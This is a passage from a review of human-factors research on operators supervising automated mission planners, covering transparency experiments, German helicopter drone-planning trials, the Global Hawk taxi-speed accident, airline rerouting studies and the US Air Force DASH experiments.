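This is good evidence that showing operators the planner's reasons and uncertainty can reduce both kinds of error at once. But participants saw only three bad plans at each level, so one decision changed a person's rejection rate by 33 percentage points. A planner that is wrong three times in eight also keeps people alert. An operator whose planner fails once a month might give much less attention to its statement about fog.

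Stowers, Barnes and colleagues later ran a base-defence experiment with three levels of transparency, reported in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft count it among the experiments in which transparency improved people's use of advice without slowing them down or increasing their workload, and among those with higher ratings for trust and usability.

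### An experiment in which only acceptance improved

Tatasciore and colleagues' experiment had more decisions per person and a planner whose own calculations were faulty. In it, 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, half with low transparency and half with high.

Each vehicle had scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Lower scores were better, and each mission weighted them differently. A mission with weights of 80%, 10% and 10% was easy because one score carried most of the weight, while weights of 45%, 45% and 10% made a mission hard. The map also showed four symbols for conditions such as rain. Between one and three of these lay on a vehicle's path and changed its scores. An alerts window listed the same conditions and their effects.

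Software called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as Plan A, and the student had 25 seconds to accept it or choose Plan B. Plan A was wrong in a quarter of the missions because the Recommender had left out a condition, miscalculated the effect of one, or both.

With low transparency, students saw a table with larger rows for the more heavily weighted scores. With high transparency, the table also showed which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each score, and bar graphs showed how it had calculated the scores. Symbols above the bars represented any conditions the Recommender had included, each with the number added or subtracted for it.

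Suppose fuel has a weight of 80%, the vehicles are equal on everything else, and the map shows rain that adds 10 to Plan A's fuel score. The graph shows scores of 30 for Plan A and 35 for Plan B, with no rain symbol above Plan A's bar. A student who compares the graph with the map can see that Plan A's score should be 40, which makes Plan B the better choice.

In 10% of the missions with a correct recommendation, the Recommender made a mistake that did not change the answer, so students had to notice errors and also work out whether they mattered.

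Half of the students also saw labels showing the Recommender's confidence. The table gives the averages for the other half.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Bad plans rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Every measure improved significantly except the rejection of bad plans. In 100 missions at low transparency, a typical student rejected about 11 good plans and accepted 7 bad ones. At high transparency, the student rejected about 7 good plans but still accepted almost 7 bad ones.

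Signal detection theory, a statistical method for separating a person's ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes, helps to explain the result. The method uses two numbers. A higher d′ means that the person is better at telling good plans from bad ones, and a lower c means that the person is more inclined to accept any plan. If z converts a percentage into a distance on the bell curve, then

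z(good plans accepted) = d′/2 − c

z(bad plans accepted) = −d′/2 − c

High transparency raised the students' average d′ from 1.79 to 2.18, so they became better at telling good plans from bad ones. But it also lowered c from −0.23 to −0.40, so they agreed with the Recommender more readily. Putting these averages into the formulas suggests that the improvement in d′ alone would have raised the rejection of bad plans by about six percentage points, but the stronger tendency to agree offset about five of them.

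In 20 practice missions without the Recommender, the same students chose the right vehicle 84% of the time and took 14 seconds. With the Recommender, they were right about 82% of the time at low transparency and 87% at high transparency. The comparison is rough because the practice missions came first, but it suggests that poorly explained recommendations saved time without improving decisions.

### How much the difference matters

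The value of these results depends on how much harm each of the two errors does. On the river mission, a good plan earned 10 points, a bad plan lost 40, and a plan the operator made by hand earned 6. If operators always replace a rejected plan with a manual one, Tatasciore and colleagues' figures give an average of 5.3 points per mission with low transparency and 5.6 with high. Mercado and colleagues' figures give 0.1 points with the basic plan and 4.9 with reasons and uncertainty.

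Most of the larger gain comes from rejecting more bad plans, since approving one is by far the worse error. These planners are so unreliable that even with the most transparent display, the average score stays below the 6 points for planning by hand. An operator with time to plan by hand should do that instead of using either planner.

Both experiments also made rejecting a plan less risky than it would be in a real mission, because Plan B was the right answer whenever Plan A was wrong. Operators therefore could not correctly reject a plan and then replace it with another bad one, which is one of the outcomes that Chen and colleagues list.

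### More confidence, more agreement

Other Australian experiments have generally found the same pattern as Tatasciore and colleagues, who summarise several of them. In two experiments by Tatasciore and co-workers, published in 2023 and 2024, transparency helped people distinguish good advice from bad but also made them more inclined to agree. It improved their acceptance of good advice more than their rejection of bad advice. Workload did not change in either experiment, and trust rose only in the later one.

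In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and others, greater transparency made participants more inclined to agree with advice, less likely to reject bad advice, and worse at telling good advice from bad. Designers therefore cannot assume that extra information is harmless.

The planner's reputation for reliability also seems to matter. Gegoff and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, varied transparency and the Recommender's reliability. They compared two fairly transparent displays and left out the barest one because it had consistently led to poor results elsewhere. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, participants knew how reliable the Recommender was. Greater transparency helped them reject bad advice when they knew the Recommender was less reliable, but they went on accepting bad advice when they knew it was more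 reliable, perhaps because they did not look closely at the explanation. Transparency also made correct decisions faster and raised trust.

An operator might do better if the planner signalled when its advice needed a closer look. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this with the other half of their students, who saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each plan. The students knew that "highly" meant it would be right 90% of the time and "somewhat" meant 60%.

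| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Bad plans rejected | 74% | 64% |

The labels mainly changed how often students agreed with the Recommender. Students were no better at telling good plans from bad with one label than with the other, and overall they did no better than students without labels. When the Recommender was highly confident and wrong, they accepted the bad plan more than a third of the time. High transparency did not significantly reduce this effect, although students could have used the graphs to find the error.

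Asking operators whether they trust a planner will not reveal this problem. In the main comparison, students' trust rose, but they still accepted bad plans as often as before. Like the confidence ratings in the MIT experiment on adjustable goals, this rise does not show whether trust had become better calibrated.

The overall benefit of transparency is modest. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a study of whether operators should choose how much information to see, reports that transparency improved how accurately people used advice by an average of 0.43 standard deviations in its researchers' earlier experiments. This average does not separate accepting good plans from rejecting bad ones.

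### Can the operator verify the explanation?

The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps somebody decide only if it lets them verify the answer. A route drawn beside a restricted zone does this, because anyone can see whether the two cross. The statement "Panther is suitable for this task" may make the plan sound more convincing, but it gives an operator who doubts it nothing to check it against.

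Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made an answer easy to verify. If checking an explanation takes as long as solving the problem, a busy person has a good reason not to check it.

Mercado and colleagues' results fit this argument fairly well. Their participants had messages to compare with the planner's reasons, and they rejected more bad plans when they could see those reasons. The experiment does not prove that they compared the two. A sentence about fog might also have made them more suspicious of the planner in general, but then they would have rejected more good plans too, and they did not.

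The results with the Recommender are harder to reconcile with the argument. Students could verify its graphs by comparing each symbol with the map, yet they did not reject more bad plans. This may be because checking took effort. A missing symbol is easy to overlook, and a student who found one still had to work out whether it changed the answer. Students also decided about a second faster with high transparency, which could mean that the graphs made checking easier or that students checked less.

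Another possibility is that the graphs helped mainly by making students agree more often with advice that was usually right. Students would then accept more good plans without verifying them. This cannot be the whole explanation, because students also became better at telling good plans from bad, but it would account for much of the difference between the two rates.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave some participants a recommendation and the information supporting it, and gave others only the information, leaving them to choose a vehicle themselves. Participants without a recommendation appeared to examine the information more closely, but extra information improved decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

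The researchers had predicted the reverse. If checking an answer is easier than finding one, as it is for a model checker, the result supports the argument about verification, because people could use the information to test a recommendation even when it did not help them find an answer. But the same result would also be expected if extra information makes people more willing to follow a recommendation that is usually right. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by recording how often people check. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) measured verification rates in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. A stronger test would also make some errors obvious and others laborious to find, and compare how many bad plans people accept in each case.

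### A faithful explanation of a wrong plan

Even an explanation that is easy to follow is not an independent check. Suppose builders dug a trench across the base road yesterday, and the planner's map does not show it. Plan A sends Panther along the road. At level 2, the planner gives the clear road as its reason for choosing Panther, and at level 3 it predicts that Panther will arrive in four minutes. Both statements accurately describe how the planner reached its decision, but they are wrong because of the trench.

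The explanation is still useful to an operator who drove past the trench this morning. The plan alone might not remind the operator of the trench, but "Panther will move quickly on the base road" does. The explanation reveals an assumption, and the operator needs another source of information to check it. Without one, the explanation only makes the plan look better supported.

Both main experiments gave participants that other source. Mercado and colleagues provided intelligence messages and the commander's intent, and the Recommender's users had a map and an alerts window that showed the conditions it had missed. In both cases, participants had accurate evidence against a bad plan. Neither experiment tested what happens when the planner and the operator rely on the same wrong map. Operators would then see nothing that distinguishes a bad plan from a good one, so they could not reliably reject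 it, and rejection rates would probably be lower than 73% or 81%.

A display can at least warn operators that the planner's information may be out of date. Chen and colleagues proposed that IMPACT show the reliability of each source behind a plan, for example by marking an old weather report in red. They cite an experiment by Rovira and others that used green, yellow and red to show reliability. Being busy hurt participants' performance less with the colours than without them.

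Showing people the age of a report can also confuse them. In an experiment by Wright and others that Bhaskara reviews, participants guided a convoy of manned and unmanned vehicles through a simulated city while software recommended changes of route. Some saw only the recommendation, some also saw a reason such as dense fog, and some saw both the reason and how long ago it had been reported. Participants who saw the reason alone accepted the fewest bad recommendations. Those who also saw the age of the report accepted significantly more and trusted the software significantly more. They did not do significantly better than participants who saw no reason.

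## German trials of planning jointly with the machine

Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich, a university of the German armed forces, had helicopter pilots and software build plans together. In this approach, called mixed-initiative planning, either the person or the software may take the next step. In the transparency experiments, by contrast, people judged plans that software had already finished.

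*Cooperation of Human and Artificial Intelligence on the Planning and Execution* (Strenzke, 2019) describes a planner of this kind and its simulator trials, which took place no later than 2011. A transport helicopter carries soldiers into hostile territory while three drones fly about five minutes ahead and photograph the ground with thermal cameras. One pilot flies the helicopter while the other, the pilot in command, plans the mission, directs the drones and identifies the vehicles they find. Each drone needs about 12 tasks, such as crossing the front line or photographing a stretch of the route, so the full plan contains about 36.

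Strenzke thought nobody could tell in advance whether the pilot or the software would do better at a given problem, so he did not simply divide the planning between them. He cites an experiment by Malasky and others on grouping targets for drone attacks, in which the software beat people on one problem, tied on another and lost on three. In one problem that the software handled badly, a wall of missile launchers protected valuable targets. People saw that destroying one launcher would open a way through, but the software's method of assessing threats did not detect this.

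The parts of a mission also depend on each other. Time spent flying in limits the options for flying out, so a pilot and a planner working on separate halves would keep disrupting each other's choices.

### Who may change the plan

| Part of the plan | What the pilot can do | What the software can do |
|---|---|---|
| A single drone task | Add, delete or start it | Propose adding or starting it if the pilot is running late |
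| Gaps between a drone's tasks | Leave them open | Fill in the routes and standard procedures |
| The helicopter's route | Choose landing sites and flight corridors, and ask for a new or better route | Calculate the route |
| The whole mission | Accept or reject a new plan | Propose one if the current plan no longer meets the mission's goals |

The software first notifies the pilot that a drone needs another task. The pilot can then press a button to see a suggestion, such as flying from the base to the pickup zone, and press another to accept it. This is management by consent, applied to one task at a time. The pilot cannot start such a dialogue, and the software does not start one while the pilot keeps up with the schedule. Strenzke limited whole-mission proposals to cases such as a new order or a threatened landing site, because frequent ones would have excluded the pilot from the planning.

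Two copies of the same planner run in the background. The completing planner keeps the tasks the pilot has entered fixed and plans the rest of the mission around them. The software uses this plan to identify which tasks are missing and when each must start. The free planner ignores the pilot's tasks and uses only the mission orders and the current situation.

Comparing the two plans could reveal a poor choice by the pilot. Strenzke suggests that software might wait 20 seconds and then check whether the plans differ by 10,000 cost points, the amount the planner added for landing at a threatened site. The version in the trials did not routinely make this comparison. It warned pilots about missing or late tasks, but not about badly chosen ones. If the pilot's tasks broke the planner's rules, the completing planner failed to find a plan and did not report the reason.

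It is also unclear when the software should warn the pilot. An early warning leaves time for an easy correction, but the pilot may have a good reason for the choice that the software's model does not include. A late warning is more likely to be correct, but it may leave the pilot too little time to act on it.

### The drone on the other route

During the trials, pilots usually sent two drones along the helicopter's main route and one along an alternative. The free planner tended to send as many as it could along the main route. Its cost formula, slightly simplified, explains why:

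cost = sum over all legs of (k − drones) × length × cost per kilometre + penalties

Here "drones" is the number of drones that have photographed a leg of the helicopter's route, and k is a constant. Each extra drone lowers the leg's point total. Suppose the main and alternative routes are both 10 km long, k is 4 and each kilometre adds 1 point.

| | Helicopter flies the main route | A threat forces it onto the alternative |
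|---|---|---|
| All three drones on the main route | 10 | 40 |
| Two on the main route, one on the alternative | 20 | 30 |

The planner did not account for undiscovered threats, so it compared only the figures in the middle column. The pilots also considered the right-hand column. With these figures, splitting the drones is better only if a threat on the main route is more likely than not. But the formula gives as much weight to the third drone as to the first, and a pilot may reasonably think that the first look at a route matters most. If the costs for zero, one, two and three drones were instead 40, 20, 12 and 10, splitting them would be better once the chance of a threat exceeded about 9%.

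The pilots' caution suited the missions, each of which included a threat to an intended landing site. It is also the best example in the trials of an unstated aim entering a plan early. The pilot could send a drone down the other route without having to specify in the software why a reserve was valuable.

The pilots made the plans worse, as measured by the planner's own formula. Strenzke compared the two planners on 395 planning requests. The best plans averaged 9 cost points when the software worked alone and 4,542 when it had to respect the pilot's tasks. Part of this difference was inevitable, since fixing some tasks can never lower the cost of the best possible plan. The completing planner was also slower on average, even though having some tasks fixed could have helped it find a good plan sooner.

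### What eight pilots made of the advice

Eight German Army helicopter pilots, with 830 to 5,100 flying hours, trained for two days and flew in four fixed crews. Each pilot commanded two missions of 30 to 45 minutes, one with the planning assistant and one without. In every mission, a new order arrived after the crew completed the first transport task.

The assistant did not significantly change how well the drones scouted the helicopter's route. Pilots using it reported less time pressure and remembered the drones' task lists better, and both differences were statistically significant. Their overall workload scores did not differ significantly.

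It is unclear whether the assistant caused either improvement. All the missions with it took place over southern Germany, and all those without it took place over the north. The layout of one of the four missions also made events harder to track, and the flying pilot's own assistant software ran in a different mode in each condition. With only eight pilots, these differences could easily hide a real effect or create the appearance of one.

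The pilots found advice on single tasks more sensible than proposals for whole missions. On a scale from −3 to +3, seven pilots gave the single-task advice an average of 1.7. Four pilots gave the whole-mission proposals an average of 0.3, but they disagreed widely. This is only weak support for planning in small steps, because the whole-mission proposals came when the orders or the threats had just changed and planning was hardest. Some of these proposals also contained obvious detours.

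Pilots followed 55 of 74 pieces of advice and accepted 14 of 17 proposals. Strenzke takes this as a sign of quality, but he also repeats Thomas Sheridan's warning that acceptance may reflect either sound judgement or obedience. His observations support the warning. Some of the eight pilots under-relied on the machine, rejecting most proposals, including helpful ones. Others over-relied on it, accepting poor proposals, such as a task that only moved a drone to a new place when it could have photographed the route on the way. Both problems appeared even when the proposal was a single task. Strenzke did not measure trust, so he could not say why the pilots differed.

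The assistant also did not explain why a task was useful or which goal it served, so a pilot who wondered about a proposal had to work out the reason or guess.

One fault produced plans that followed all the planner's rules but looked absurd to pilots. Early versions of the planner let soldiers walk all the way to their target. Strenzke heavily penalized walking and stopped the soldiers from crossing the front line on foot, which solved the problem for the first order. But in two of the missions, the second group of soldiers was already beyond the front line. The planner sometimes ran out of time before finding anything better than a long march, and the crew saw a helicopter plan with no pickup or landing for the soldiers. The pilots did not know why the plan had gone wrong. Strenzke later limited how far soldiers could walk.

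### From manual planning to a single proposal

How much of the planning to leave to the pilot was the subject of a later Munich experiment. Roth and Schulte (2022), in *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications*, gave the helicopter pilot a further problem. Other units, such as a convoy, could ask to borrow one of the three drones, and the pilot had to fit the request into the existing plan. The researchers defined four levels of help:

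- **Manual:** the pilot works out the change alone.
- **Alternatives:** the software offers workable changes without ranking them.
- **Selection:** the software offers the best change it can find for each drone, which gives three options.
- **Proposal:** the software offers the change it rates highest. The pilot can modify it by choosing a different drone or a different place in the schedule.

At the "alternatives" level, the display shows the consequences of each option, such as a delay to another task, but the pilot has to decide without help which consequences matter more. At the "selection" level, the software has already discarded most of the options, leaving three. Roth and Schulte wanted these three to differ clearly, since a pilot who dislikes something about one plan will probably find the same fault in a similar one.

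Ten military helicopter pilots each flew six missions of 10 to 15 minutes. Time was short, so the researchers left out the "selection" level.

| | Manual | Alternatives | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, from 0 to 6 | 2.05 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Seconds to deal with a request | 25.2 | 17.9 | 16.7 |
| Error in recalling the drones' positions | 1.91 | 1.86 | 2.39 |

These averages suggest that comparing alternatives is harder for the pilot than handling a single proposal, but keeps the pilot better informed and makes the plan easier to remember. Roth and Schulte say that the results are not statistically significant, although they call some of the differences significant in their discussion. The table is best read as a set of hypotheses for a larger trial.

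If the pattern is real, ranking the options isn't worthwhile. Most of the time saved came from offering alternatives, and some of that saving may have come from the buttons, which were further apart in the manual version. Offering a single proposal instead saved only another 1.3 seconds, and pilots then had a worse idea of where their drones were, which makes it harder to judge the next proposal.

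In their experiment, Roth and Schulte counted a faster response as better performance and did not measure whether pilots chose good changes. A pilot can also respond quickly by accepting a proposal without looking at it.

### Comparing plans in a fighter cockpit

In a concept from the German Aerospace Center, the pilot does less of the drafting. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a screen for a fighter pilot who manages several drones. The software drafts complete plans. The pilot sets objectives and priorities, chooses between plans and can adapt them.

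Like the designers of the US Navy's MiDAS display, Ernst and colleagues began with an abstraction hierarchy. The plan's expected success rate is at the top, with compliance with the mission's objectives and the level of risk below it. Icons below those show the state of things such as timing, use of resources and danger to the drones. Grey means no problem, yellow a moderate problem and red a serious one. The pilot can click on an icon for details.

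In one example, a missile system appears near an airfield that eight drones are about to attack. The software offers two new plans beside the current one, and the pilot can compare which drone each plan sends to which target, and when. The comparison helps when one plan achieves more but carries more risk, because the choice then depends on the commander's priorities.

The success rate at the top is harder to interpret. Another example shows a plan with 60% compliance, 80% risk and a 40% success rate. Ernst and colleagues say that the two lower measures add up to the overall rate, but they give no formula. Treating 80% risk as 20% safety and averaging that with 60% compliance would produce 40%. By that formula, a plan that kept the drones at home, with 0% compliance and 0% risk, would have a success rate of 50%. A pilot comparing plans needs to know whether the figure is a probability or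 a score of this kind.

In interviews and workshops, fighter pilots helped identify which properties of a plan matter. Ernst and colleagues report no findings from these sessions on whether pilots understood the plans or chose well between them. Their next step is an evaluation with fighter pilots. Earlier studies of the coloured icons found that airline and drone pilots could accurately spot abnormal conditions, but spotting a drone in trouble is a different task from judging a plan before it is carried out.

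### Is a shared plan easier to check?

A pilot can judge one proposed task quickly, and the pilots' habit of keeping a drone on the alternative route shows that they can add aims the software lacks. But pilots can approve a series of reasonable tasks and still end up with a bad plan. Suppose the software proposes, one at a time, that each of the three drones photograph the main route. Each proposal is reasonable when it appears, but accepting all three leaves no drone for the alternative landing site. Strenzke argues that the parts of a mission depend on each other, which is a good reason to plan jointly but also means that a pilot who has approved every task has not yet checked the plan.

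Time is another difficulty. A pilot who spends five seconds checking each of 36 tasks needs three minutes. There is time for that before take-off, but Strenzke's pilots saw little need for help then. They were somewhat more interested in help with replanning in flight, when they felt rushed. Over hostile territory, they were willing to wait about 35 seconds for a new plan. The completing planner produced its first plan in 14 seconds on average but took 93 to reach its best one, so pilots would often have had to work with a plan that could still be improved.

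A pilot who helped write a plan may also judge it poorly. After spending ten minutes building a route around one landing site, the pilot may be slow to see that the site was a mistake. The German trials provide no evidence on this, because nobody compared how pilots judged plans they had helped make with how other pilots judged the same plans. Researchers could test it by planting faults in jointly made plans and having two pilots look for them, one who helped make the plan and one who had not seen it.

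The helicopter's second pilot could not easily serve as the newcomer, because that pilot is flying the aircraft and does not follow the drones' tasks. Strenzke suggests adding a separate plan checker to find flaws in the pilot's plan and describe them clearly, which the planner that completes the plan could not do. The checker could report, for example, that a drone will reach the landing site after the helicopter.

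## Faulty plans and whether people catch them

A separate plan checker like the one Strenzke suggested helps only if it checks the part of the plan the aircraft ends up following. In December 1999, a US Air Force drone ran off a runway because its mission plan contained an absurd taxi speed in a part nobody had validated.

### A taxi speed of 155 knots

The drone was a Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance aircraft that operates automatically from taxi to landing. Its crew prepare a mission plan and then mostly monitor the flight, so the aircraft will follow a faulty plan on the runway unless somebody catches the error first.

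Williams (2006), in *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how the speed got into the plan. The planning software used 155 knots, about 290 km/h, as the aircraft's speed in a descent. To decide which legs were descents, it compared the altitudes of consecutive waypoints:

if the altitudes differ by more than a set amount, speed for the leg = 155 knots

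According to Williams, the rule applied whether or not the aircraft was in the air. The developers had not expected two taxi waypoints to differ in altitude by more than the set amount, but two did, so the software entered the descent speed for a leg on the ground.

The aircraft would follow that leg only if something went wrong. *Innovative Development*, a review of the flight tests by the research organisation RAND, describes what happened on 6 December. A temperature problem in the electronics compartment cut the mission short, and the command to return early switched the aircraft to a contingency plan. Air traffic at Edwards Air Force Base in California then forced it onto a secondary contingency plan for landing and taxiing. It landed without trouble, but when it began to taxi, it accelerated, failed to make a turn and ended up with its nose in the desert sand. A turn at 155 knots requires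 about 240 times the sideways force of the same turn at 10 knots, because the force rises with the square of the speed.

The Air Force confirmed that the aircraft had received a mistaken command to taxi at 155 knots, according to Aviation Week's *High taxi speed caused Global Hawk accident, board says*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Aerospace World* (2000) reports $5.3 million in damage. The accounts disagree about the location. Williams says the drone landed at an alternate airport, but the Air Force and RAND both place the accident at Edwards.

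Writing and validating a Global Hawk mission plan took three to five weeks, with ten days set aside for validation, according to an Air Force accident board's report of February 2000. But *Innovative Development* reports that nobody had validated the taxi commands for this contingency. The test staff were working on five or more mission plans at a time, using planning software that did not suit long flights with hundreds of waypoints. The Air Force squadron that helped with the planning said afterwards that it had expected a breakdown.

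Colonel James Heald, president of the accident board, blamed "a combination of known software problems" between the Air Force's general planning system and the one specific to the aircraft. Williams cites the accident as an example of how hard it is for developers to foresee every situation. Both could be right if the developers missed the problem when they wrote the rule and someone discovered it later. But if the problem was known by December, the accident was easier to prevent than Williams's account suggests, because a team can add a check for a known fault before anyone repairs the software.

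A speed limit would have been enough. In the notation of the Air Force Research Laboratory's requirement checks, with an illustrative limit of 20 knots, it is

□(taxiing → speed ≤ 20 knots)

A person can write this requirement without knowing how the planner chooses speeds, but the checking software needs a reliable way to recognize a taxi leg, such as a map of the airfield. If the software used the planner's altitude rule, it would classify the faulty leg as a descent and accept 155 knots.

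The check also has to cover every branch of the plan. Suppose an aircraft can turn back at any of 100 waypoints and has three possible plans for landing and taxiing. A person who spends five minutes on each of the 300 combinations needs 25 hours, and will be tempted to concentrate on the likely ones. Software can almost instantly compare every speed in the plan with a limit, including those in branches nobody expects to use.

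The crew did not know about the 155 knots, so the accident provides little evidence about whether they trusted the planner too much. Heald said that events moved too fast for them to stop the aircraft from leaving the runway. Williams recommends keeping pilots more aware of what an aircraft is about to do, but also warns that people who work with automation become worse at detecting its errors. At Edwards, the crew could have used that information while the aircraft was standing still, because once it was moving they had only seconds to veto the plan. A screen that showed "next leg: taxi at 155 knots" before they gave the command would have given them an obvious reason to refuse.

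The programme changed its validation procedures after the accident. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, the Air Force grounded the Global Hawk until March 2000 and cancelled its part in five of the last seven planned exercises.

A speed limit would not catch a sensible instruction that relies on false data. Williams also describes the crash of a Fire Scout, a Navy drone helicopter, in November 2000. Damage to its antennas during ground handling made its radar altimeter read two feet while it was hovering at 500. When commanded to land, the helicopter descended two feet, its software registered a landing, and the engine shut down. Stopping the engine after landing is the right procedure, so a check based on the same altimeter would have passed it. Comparing the altimeter reading with a height from satellite navigation would have shown a difference of almost 500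 feet.

### Airline pilots and a poor route

The published accounts of the Global Hawk accident don't mention anyone examining the bad speed and accepting it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave experienced people a poor plan and recorded how they handled it. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, rerouted simulated airliners around storms while thinking aloud.

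Each pilot used one of three versions of the planning tool, with ten pilots per version:

- **Drawing only:** the pilot chose the waypoints, and the computer calculated fuel, arrival times and the most economical altitudes.
- **Suggestion on request:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic suggestion:** the pilot had the same tools, but the computer also proposed a route at the start of each case, with no turbulence or rain allowed.

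In the third of four cases, the computer automatically suggested a bad route. The flight was from Cheyenne to San Antonio, with thunderstorms scattered along the way. The suggested eastern route passed between two severe storms and very close to the forecast position of another. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have grown together and closed the gap. A cautious pilot would have allowed for that, but the computer treated the forecast as certain. A western route was better, although it included some turbulence.

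One of the ten pilots who could only draw routes chose the eastern one, compared with three of the ten who could request a suggestion and four of the ten who received it automatically.

This looks like over-reliance, but the numbers are small, and Layton and colleagues report no significance test for them. If automatic suggestions made no difference compared with drawing only, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still appear about 15% of the time. Layton and colleagues' conclusion that a design was able to "induce" 40% of the pilots to choose a poor plan is too strong, because one pilot in ten chose the same route with no suggestion. The difference of 30 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect, but it is very uncertain.

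The tool's suggestions also helped in other cases. In the second case, going north around a storm was faster because of the winds. Four of the ten pilots who drew their own routes went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three of the ten had not looked at the map of winds. Only one of the twenty pilots with access to suggestions did not choose the northern route. In the Texas case, one pilot without suggestions drew a route around the whole storm system that used 24% more fuel than the western route. Removing the suggestions would therefore have prevented some errors and caused others.

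### When the suggestion arrives

The first case shows most clearly how a suggestion can change the way people examine a plan. A line of storms blocked the original route, and all thirty pilots chose to go around it to the north rather than the south. At one waypoint on the northern route, they could stay north for another leg or turn towards the destination, close to the edge of the forecast storm.

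Pilots who drew the route had to choose that leg themselves, so they enlarged the map, noticed how close the shorter leg came to the storm, and wondered what would happen if the forecast were wrong. Six of the ten chose a wider path. Most of the pilots with suggestions saw a finished route on the national map, thought it looked fine and accepted it. Nine of ten in each of the two groups with suggestions took the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who drew their own. All of these routes were acceptable, so this case shows a difference in how people thought rather than a mistake.

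The timing of the suggestion also mattered. Nine of the ten pilots who had to ask for a suggestion displayed the available airways, the network of permitted paths from which a pilot builds a detailed alternative. Only five of the ten who received one automatically did. A pilot who asks for a route has usually looked at the weather already and formed some idea of the answer. One pilot decided to go north, then requested a route and remarked that it was about what he had in mind. He could compare the suggestion with his own judgement, whereas a pilot who sees it first may only look for reasons to reject it.

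The later cases contradict the idea that early suggestions make people lazy. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group worked out routes in more than one general direction around the storm.

| Case | Drawing only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Oakland to Joliet | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | 5 | 3 | 9 |
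| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | 6 | 5 | 9 |

In the Texas case, the pilots with automatic suggestions compared directions most often, and the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Comparing may have been easier for them because they started with one route on the screen and had to add only one more. Every pilot also saw the cases in the same order, so some may have learned to question the suggestions as they went along.

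Looking at more routes did not protect the pilots. Several in the automatic group saw the eastern route, worked out the western one, and found moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third. They rejected the western route for that reason alone and returned to the eastern one without testing it similarly. One later said he preferred the western route after all. The pilots treated the suggested eastern route as a default and kept it once they had found something wrong with the alternative.

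The pilot who chose the eastern route without a suggestion made a related mistake. He picked each waypoint to avoid the nearest storm and never compared the two complete routes. Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. It describes the outcome, but a designer needs to know which comparison the pilot failed to make.

They suggest that the computer show the best route in each general direction, such as one north and one south of a storm. The pilot would then have to choose between them and might look more closely at the weather. But they warn that people could still focus on the routes offered and overlook a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor. They also suggest a warning when a route passes too close to a developing storm. In the Texas case, a warning would have shown the uncertainty about the eastern route, where the pilots were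 not looking for it.

### The DASH trials

Computers can now offer far more than two alternative plans. In 2025, the US Air Force tested this in three experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The experiments covered battle management, which includes deciding which aircraft and weapons to use against which targets. They did not test one person supervising several drones, but they are relevant because they show how many plans the machines produced and how many of those were sound.

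In DASH-2, teams of developers had two weeks to build tools for planning strikes. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), human staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the machines produced ten in roughly eight seconds, a rate of 4,500 an hour. Two vendors reportedly each exceeded that rate, producing over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

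Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the wider battle-management programme, said that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", but gave no error rate. The mistakes he described were subtle, such as failing to account for which sensor suits the weather. A busy reviewer would find such a mistake hard to spot, because the plan's routes, timings and targets can still be sensible. Claude blamed the short development time and expected later tools to make fewer mistakes.

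The Air Force's DASH-3 experiment, held in Las Vegas in September 2025, compared tools from six companies with military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled ship. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48% of the human plans. People took about 19 minutes, and the tools were up to 90% faster.

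The Air Force judged the plans itself, in an experiment it had organised to explore such tools. Breaking Defense does not report the criteria, the number of plans or whether the assessors knew which ones came from machines. Assessors who know a plan came from a machine may judge it more leniently or more strictly. To reduce this bias, the Air Force could have several assessors mark plans presented in a common format, without telling them who wrote each one, and then publish how often they disagreed.

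The headline comparison is also between the best of six tools, at 97%, and the human plans as a group, at 48%. If the other five tools had averaged 60%, for example, the average for all six would be about 66%. That would still be better than 48%, but a buyer who did not know in advance which tool would do best could expect much less than 97%.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme's cross-functional team, acknowledged further reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems under time pressure. Most had trained for air operations, but the problems also involved ships and electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, and people forgot or confused some of the details. But the company behind the best tool had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software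 could use, so the result partly reflects that company's preparation. Experienced planners working on a familiar problem with their usual data would probably do better than 48%.

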